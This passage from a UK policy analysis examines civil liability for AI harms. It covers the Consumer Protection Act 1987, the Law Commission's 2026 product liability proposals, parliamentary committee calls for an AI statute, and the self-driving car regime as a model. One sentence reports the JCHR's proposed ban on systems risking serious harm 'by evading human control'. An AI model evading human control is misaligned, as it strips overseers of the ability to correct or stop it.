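Section 1 of the Act defines a product as "any goods or electricity" and includes components. This definition is the main difficulty for AI, because software on its own is neither goods nor electricity. The Law Commission doubts that the Act applies to such software, and the UKJT reads the Act as covering AI only inside physical products such as robots. Strict liability could therefore apply to a model that a manufacturer builds into a machine but not to the same model when a customer downloads it.

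Producers also have several defences. The most important for AI is the development risks defence in section 4. Under this defence, a producer is not liable if, given the state of science and technology at the time, nobody making similar products could "be expected to have discovered the defect". Another defence applies if the defect did not exist when the producer supplied the product. A component maker has a defence if the defect was wholly due to the design of the finished product, or to instructions from that product's maker.

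### The October 2026 proposals

On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission published *Product liability*, a consultation paper on reforming this regime. The consultation is open until 14 January 2027. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade sponsors the project, which covers products in general, with a particular focus on digital ones. The table compares the main provisional proposals, as listed on the Law Commission's *Product liability* project page, with the current law.

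| Issue | The Act now | Provisional proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Goods and electricity; probably not software alone | Add software and AI systems, however supplied, and design features of social media and other online platforms |
| Who may be liable | Producers, own-branders, importers and sometimes suppliers | Add online marketplaces, UK authorised representatives and fulfilment service providers (firms that store and ship goods for sellers) |
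| Proving a defect | The claimant must prove it | A clearer test of defect, a rebuttable presumption of defect, and a risk-sharing mechanism, with provision for exceptional evidential difficulties |
| Damage | Injury and private property | Add property in mixed private and professional use, destroyed or corrupted data, and a new framework for psychiatric harm |
| Final time limit | Ten years from supply | Restart the period after a substantial modification by a producer; allow 25 years for latent harm |
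| Defences | Include development risks | Keep the existing defences, with updates for digital products |

Once a rebuttable presumption of defectiveness applies, the court treats the product as defective unless the defendant proves otherwise. This directly addresses the opacity problem, because the developer usually has the test records and the engineers, and the injured person has neither. However, a claimant might still have to prove that the defect caused her injury.

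The Law Commission wants to clarify who is liable when someone substantially modifies a product after supply. This matters for AI products because they change after sale. A manufacturer's software update that changes how a robot moves may well count as a substantial modification, and so may a contractor's fine-tuning of a foundation model. A robot that changes by learning from the home it works in is harder to classify, since nobody modified it in the ordinary sense.

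The new categories of defendant could help people harmed by foreign products. Someone who downloads an app directly from a company in California may have no British importer to sue. An authorised representative in the UK would be easier to sue than the company, but the proposal would help little if the company has not appointed one.

The European Union has acted first with a new Product Liability Directive, which covers a wider range of products and allows courts to presume a defect in certain circumstances, according to CMS. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. In England and Wales, the Law Commission's final report should come in October 2027, according to Osborne Clarke. Ministers would then normally have a year to respond in full, so a new Act before late 2028 seems unlikely.

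Ministers have nevertheless begun to build on the review. In the budget of 28 October 2026, the government promised to consult in 2027 on insecure technology and to "consider where liability for cyber breaches should sit". Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, called this the first formal pledge by a British government to examine that question. The pledge is one bullet point in a 166-page document, and it is unclear whether ministers mean civil liability, statutory duties on software vendors or both. Still, the pledge is a change from 2023, when DSIT thought it too soon to decide anything about liability for AI.

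### What would change in the three examples

The 2025 paper considers the robot case only under negligence law, so readers can only infer how the Act and the new proposals would apply to its examples.

Existing law covers the robot case best, because the robot is a physical product, the infant suffered a personal injury, and people are surely entitled to expect that a household robot will not attack a baby. The family could probably already sue the manufacturer under the 1987 Act, no matter how careful its developers had been. The presumption of defect would make the claim easier if the manufacturer argued that something else had caused the accident, such as damage to the robot after sale.

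The manufacturer's best reply would be the development risks defence. The manufacturer could say that an enormous number of tests had revealed no fault, so no producer could have discovered one. The family could answer that everyone in the industry knows such systems sometimes behave unpredictably, and that a known type of risk is not an undiscoverable defect. The outcome may depend on how specifically the court describes the defect. The Law Commission proposes to keep the existing defences, with updates, so some version of this argument would probably still arise after the reform.

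The patient with the missed tumour would gain much more. If the diagnosis system is pure software, she probably has no claim under the current Act, and Mills & Reeve think the Act is unlikely to cover most professional AI tools. Under the proposals, the system would be a product, and she could claim against its producer without proving negligence. She might also be able to claim against the foundation model's developer, as the maker of a component. The developer could use the component defence if the fault lay wholly in the design of the finished system, but not if the model was unsafe. It is less clear whether she could claim against the firm that prepared the data, because the Law Commission's list of main proposals does not mention suppliers of training data.

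She would still face two serious problems. Even a good diagnostic system, like a good radiologist, misses some tumours, so one missed tumour does not show that the system was less safe than people were entitled to expect. A presumption of defect would help her only until the producer showed that the system performed as well as anyone could reasonably demand. She would also have to show that an earlier diagnosis would have improved her outcome, a medical question that reforming product liability can't remove.

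Almost nothing would change for the investors. Product liability provides compensation and creates no criminal offences, so the prosecution would still need a person who knew of the false statements or was reckless about them. The investors' loss was also purely financial, and the new categories of damage don't include that kind of loss. The same limit would apply to Ms Smith, the rejected job applicant in DSIT's example. She would still rely on discrimination law, and the employer would still be the easiest party to sue.

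But the investors might still recover their money, even though nobody could be convicted. 5RB's *Liability for AI harms legal statement published* notes that the UKJT's statement covers negligent misstatement and deceit, and A&O Shearman's *AI liability* discusses civil liability for false statements by chatbots. A claim in deceit would face the same difficulty over knowledge and recklessness as the prosecution. Negligent misstatement instead depends on whether the company took reasonable care, which would be hard to show if it let an AI system write to investors with nobody checking.

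## The case for an AI statute and the points in dispute

Two parliamentary committees called for new AI legislation in autumn 2026. Both want to prevent harm and improve redress, but these aims need different laws. The frontier AI bill would not necessarily have compensated anyone, and liability reform would not give regulators the power to stop a dangerous release.

### The Joint Committee on Human Rights

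The Joint Committee on Human Rights (JCHR), which has six MPs and six peers, called the legal landscape "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It had launched its inquiry in July 2025, the month *AI and the Law* appeared. The committee found that many regulators deal with some AI harms but no single body coordinates them, so some people who are harmed will not get redress.

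The JCHR also complained that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, which often have less power and are worse placed to spot risks. Developers can do this by contract, which the law firm Stevens & Bolton expects to remain the main way of allocating liability within AI supply chains. The barrister Louise Hooper told the JCHR in an evidence session, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), that the law leaves businesses to work out between themselves what is reasonable. For example, a small clinic that buys a diagnostic tool may have to accept a term capping what the developer will pay if the tool fails.

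Such a term does not usually create a liability gap. The patient never signed the contract, so it cannot normally take away any claim she has against the developer. But if she sues the clinic and wins, the clinic may be unable to recover the money from the developer, which then has less reason to fix the fault. DSIT's example of Ms Smith, the rejected job applicant, raises the same problem.

The JCHR's remedy is a general AI statute. In a summary of its recommendations, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), it proposed that the bill should:

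- require due diligence at every stage of the supply chain, with duties graded by each company's role and the gravity of the risk;
- require prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights;
- ban some uses outright, after a public consultation on the details;
- require disclosure of when and how organisations use AI systems that can significantly affect people;
- create an independent regulator to hear concerns, set codes of practice and punish wrongdoing.

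Low-risk systems would face lighter rules. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that the JCHR saw the EU's AI Act as a possible starting point for the due diligence duties. The bans would also cover developing very powerful systems that risk widespread and serious harm, including by evading human control. This goes much further than anything ministers promised in the frontier AI bill.

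Most of these proposals are regulatory. Disclosure would still help injured people, since someone who does not know AI was involved is unlikely to claim. The due diligence duty would help them more, but only if the statute let them sue for a breach. The patient with the missed tumour could then rely on the developer's statutory duty, even if it was unclear whether the developer owed her a duty in negligence. If only the regulator could enforce the statutory duty, the patient might receive nothing even if the developer was fined.

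### The business committee

*Guardrails for growth*, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November 2026, concentrates on frontier AI. It lists ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. Most concern prevention, such as the lack of statutory powers to access models, require incident reports or halt deployment. One of the ten is inadequate liability and redress.

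The committee thought that five approaches might be needed together: targeted legislation on known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a digital rights framework with protections and remedies, criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm, and an international convention. It thought no single approach would be enough, and it asked the government for a strategy explaining how existing and new laws would fit together.

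The duty to prevent harm could matter most for liability, depending on how Parliament drafted it. In the Law Commission's example, a robot injured an infant despite careful testing. A duty to take reasonable steps would put the family in roughly the same position as negligence law does. An absolute duty to prevent harm would be close to strict liability, if the family could sue for a breach. It could also cover standalone software, which the Consumer Protection Act 1987 probably does not.

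Byrne's committee had recommended "introducing liability for software developers" in an earlier report, according to The Record. It did so for cyber security reasons, and the government's October 2026 pledge to consider liability for cyber breaches partly addresses the recommendation.

In early 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee asked the government to have the Law Commission review liability across the supply chain for large language models, according to Pinsent Masons. The government replied that it had engaged legal experts on liability. The Law Commission said in 2025 that a future project might focus on AI itself, for example on civil or criminal liability.

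Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, has pressed for a general statute through a private member's bill. Hooper called his bill and one from Lord Clement-Jones "a really good starting place", but private members' bills rarely become law without government support. Holmes's *The case for an AI Bill* (2026) starts from the government's own hopes for AI and growth. He told the Lords in June 2026 that he wanted common principles in statute and "AI responsible officers" in businesses.

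### The government's response

The government missed its 14 November deadline for answering the JCHR. Privacy International notes in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline passed "with no commitments". Three days later, campaign groups and academics wrote to Andy Burnham to ask for a bill with mandatory duties and an independent regulator. The Open Rights Group published their *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) on 1 December. A reply to the business committee would normally be due in mid-January 2027.

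Ministers' earlier statements give some idea of their views. In February 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told the JCHR that existing law treats liability the same way whether or not a technology is AI, and that people who suffer loss can seek compensation in contract or tort (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). The Law Commission is concerned that some of those claims would fail. Lord Murray asked whether the existing routes to redress could cope with harm on a massive scale. Narayan replied that he worried about capacity and that the question needed "a very close eye".

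In September, Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". That wording leaves room for liability reform, and Reynolds's department sponsors the Law Commission's product liability review. The three positions in early December 2026 were as follows.

| Issue | Government | Law Commission | Parliamentary committees |
|---|---|---|---|
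| Main concern | Growth, security and access to foreign models | Harm for which nobody is liable | Human rights (JCHR); frontier AI safety (business committee) |
| General AI statute | No; targeted laws where necessary | No position | Yes (JCHR); several laws working together (business committee) |
| Liability | Existing law, with product liability under review | Provisional proposals to extend strict liability to software | More responsibility for developers (JCHR); better liability and redress (business committee) |
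| Checks before release | Voluntary testing by AISI | No proposals | Prior approval for high-risk systems (JCHR); statutory access to models (business committee) |

### Liability and innovation

The Law Commission's argument about insurance and ministers' concern about burdens on business could both be right, because a clear rule can still be expensive for businesses. The October 2026 proposals would probably remove most of the doubt about whether the 1987 Act covers software, but they would also expose software producers to claims they do not face now.

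Moving liability to developers would reassure deployers such as DSIT's fictional accountancy firm, although developers would pass on some of the cost through higher prices. Britain mostly uses frontier models built abroad, so British deployers could plausibly gain more than British developers would lose.

The burden would be heaviest for small British software companies, which, unlike Google, could not absorb a large claim. In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026, transcribed by Westminster Brief, a peer raised a similar objection to regulation, fearing that red tape would favour companies with compliance departments.

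Self-driving cars provide a little evidence about whether legal responsibility deters investment. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes companies legally responsible for how their vehicles drive. Less than two years later, Narayan told the JCHR that Wayve, a British developer of self-driving software, had just raised $1.5 billion, Europe's largest funding round of the year so far. The prospect of legal responsibility evidently did not deter Wayve's investors, and a clear legal route to market may have attracted them. But Wayve's potential market is international, so the investors may have cared little about British law.

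Insurers could provide better evidence by showing whether they refuse cover or charge more when it is unclear who would be liable, and they can still submit it to the Law Commission's consultation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive will also allow a comparison, since it extends strict liability to software while the British position stays uncertain. If developers found insurance easier to get in the EU over the next few years, that would support the Law Commission's argument. Fewer product launches there would support the ministers' argument, although the EU's AI Act might be the real cause.

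### Targeted reform or a general statute

*AI and the Law* leaves open whether courts, regulators or Parliament should set duties for AI. According to A&O Shearman, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects courts to adapt existing doctrines step by step and by analogy. In the June debate, Lord Thomas, a former Lord Chief Justice, said of the common law that "on its own it is not enough". He wanted a single set of principles, with adjustments for each sector. He was mainly discussing regulation, but courts are also limited in how far they can change liability law, because they decide only the disputes brought to them and cannot rewrite the 1987 Act's definition of a product.

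Parliament could still deal with one problem at a time. The Automated Vehicles Act is the best test case, because it grew out of recommendations by the Law Commission and its Scottish counterpart. It moves much of the driver's responsibility to a company:

1. The government authorises a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive itself safely and legally. The Act requires safety principles that aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver.
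2. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer. This company is responsible for how the vehicle drives itself, and must have the money and competence to meet its obligations.
3. While the vehicle is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way it drives, for example if it speeds. That person must still take over when the vehicle properly signals the need.
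4. If the vehicle drives unsafely or illegally, the government can fine the company, order changes or suspend the authorisation. Companies also commit a crime if they give false safety information or withhold it.

Compensation comes through an earlier statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the injured person can claim from the insurer without proving that anyone was at fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. This removes much of the opacity problem for the victim, who usually can't afford to argue with a manufacturer about software the way an insurer can.

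The model could suit other AI systems that do one well-defined job. A regulator could compare the x-ray system with a competent radiologist, make one company answer for the system's performance and require that company to hold insurance. The JCHR's proposal for prior approval of high-risk systems resembles the first of these steps.

The approach used for self-driving cars suits general-purpose AI much less well. A language model can draft contracts, give medical advice and write software, so no single human standard applies to it. The company behind a self-driving car is responsible for the whole driving system, but a model's developer does not know what each deployer will build on it. Motor insurance was also compulsory long before self-driving cars existed, while most uses of a language model have no equivalent insurance requirement.

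Reform of this kind is also slow. The two commissions began their review in 2018 and reported in 2022. In 2025, ministers planned to bring the full regime into force in the second half of 2027, about nine years after the review began, and it covers only one use of AI. Parliament can move faster on narrower problems. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used these powers by October, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026).

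The best argument for a general statute is that some harms fall outside every regulator's remit. In June, a peer asked the minister what happens in an area with no competent regulator. The minister replied that consistency is not always the most important principle in regulation, which did not answer the question. As a compromise, Lord Harper, a Conservative, suggested a short Act requiring existing regulators to apply common principles. Such an Act would be close to the "due regard" duty that DSIT proposed in 2023, and would not by itself help someone whose problem no regulator covers.

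A law can cover every sector without being an AI statute. The Law Commission's product liability proposals would apply to software in hospitals, homes and offices alike. They would not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so the case for a general statute depends partly on how many serious gaps would remain and whether they share a cause. MPs asked for an analysis of gaps in AI regulation in 2023. Narayan told the JCHR in February 2026 that he had not seen a single review of this kind across AI. A thorough review of gaps in both liability and regulation would probably do more to settle the dispute than further argument about principles.

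### Acting alone

Reynolds said in December that dealing with AI risks is "not as easy" as passing a law, as Corbett (2026) reported in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. Reynolds feared that a duty to test models before release could leave Britain without access to them. According to Constantin, Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

Byrne is right about the law, since the EU's AI Act already applies to British companies that supply AI systems in the EU, as Janis Wong of the Law Society told the JCHR. But Reynolds can accept this and still expect companies to refuse Britain's terms. In his view, a country whose rules leave it with no AI companies to apply them to is no better off than one that has the companies but lacks the rules. Byrne's own committee accepted that most leading developers are outside Britain's jurisdiction.

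There is some evidence that large technology companies will accept British rules. In the June debate, the deputy chairman of Telegraph Media Group pointed out that Google had just promised publishers more control over the use of their work worldwide, after Britain's competition regulator introduced binding requirements for its search business. He took this as proof that big technology companies will not flee proportionate regulation. But search is an established business in Britain, and Google would lose a lot by leaving. A developer choosing where to launch a new model first could delay the British release and lose much less.

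Technology companies told the JCHR that they would welcome more consistent international standards, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. This supports Reynolds's preference for an international agreement, but it also suggests that companies might accept a British duty if it matched tests they already had to pass elsewhere. Developers could settle much of the argument by stating publicly which terms they would refuse.

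Reynolds's argument is considerably weaker against compensation rules. A testing duty can delay a release, makes the developer show an unreleased model to outsiders, and applies even if the model never harms anyone. A compensation rule doesn't delay releases, and it costs the developer little, apart from insurance, until someone brings a claim. Developers that sell in the EU will face strict liability for software there anyway. Compensation rules also need no new AI regulator, so officials' fear that AISI would lose its early access does not apply to them.

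Developers might still object, because a court case can force a company to disclose internal test records and nobody can yet predict the size of future claims. A company that earns little in Britain might decide the market isn't worth the risk. But this is a reason to design the rules carefully, perhaps with limits on some kinds of claim. Reynolds has offered no evidence that product liability reform would drive companies away.

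It may be harder to make foreign developers pay damages. Byrne's committee observed that Chinese developers are producing more open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Developers cannot withdraw these models from British users after release, so the threat of losing access is weaker. But a patient who won a case against a company with no British assets might never collect the money. She would probably do better to sue the British company that built its product on the model, and the Law Commission's proposals would make that easier.

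Compensation rules could not replace a frontier AI law. If a model helped someone cause a disaster, the damage might exceed its developer's assets. The developer could lose no more than those assets, so the threat of paying damages would not fully reflect the risk, and most victims might go uncompensated. This is a strong reason to check the most powerful models before release, although Reynolds's fear of losing access is also most plausible if the law requires such checks.
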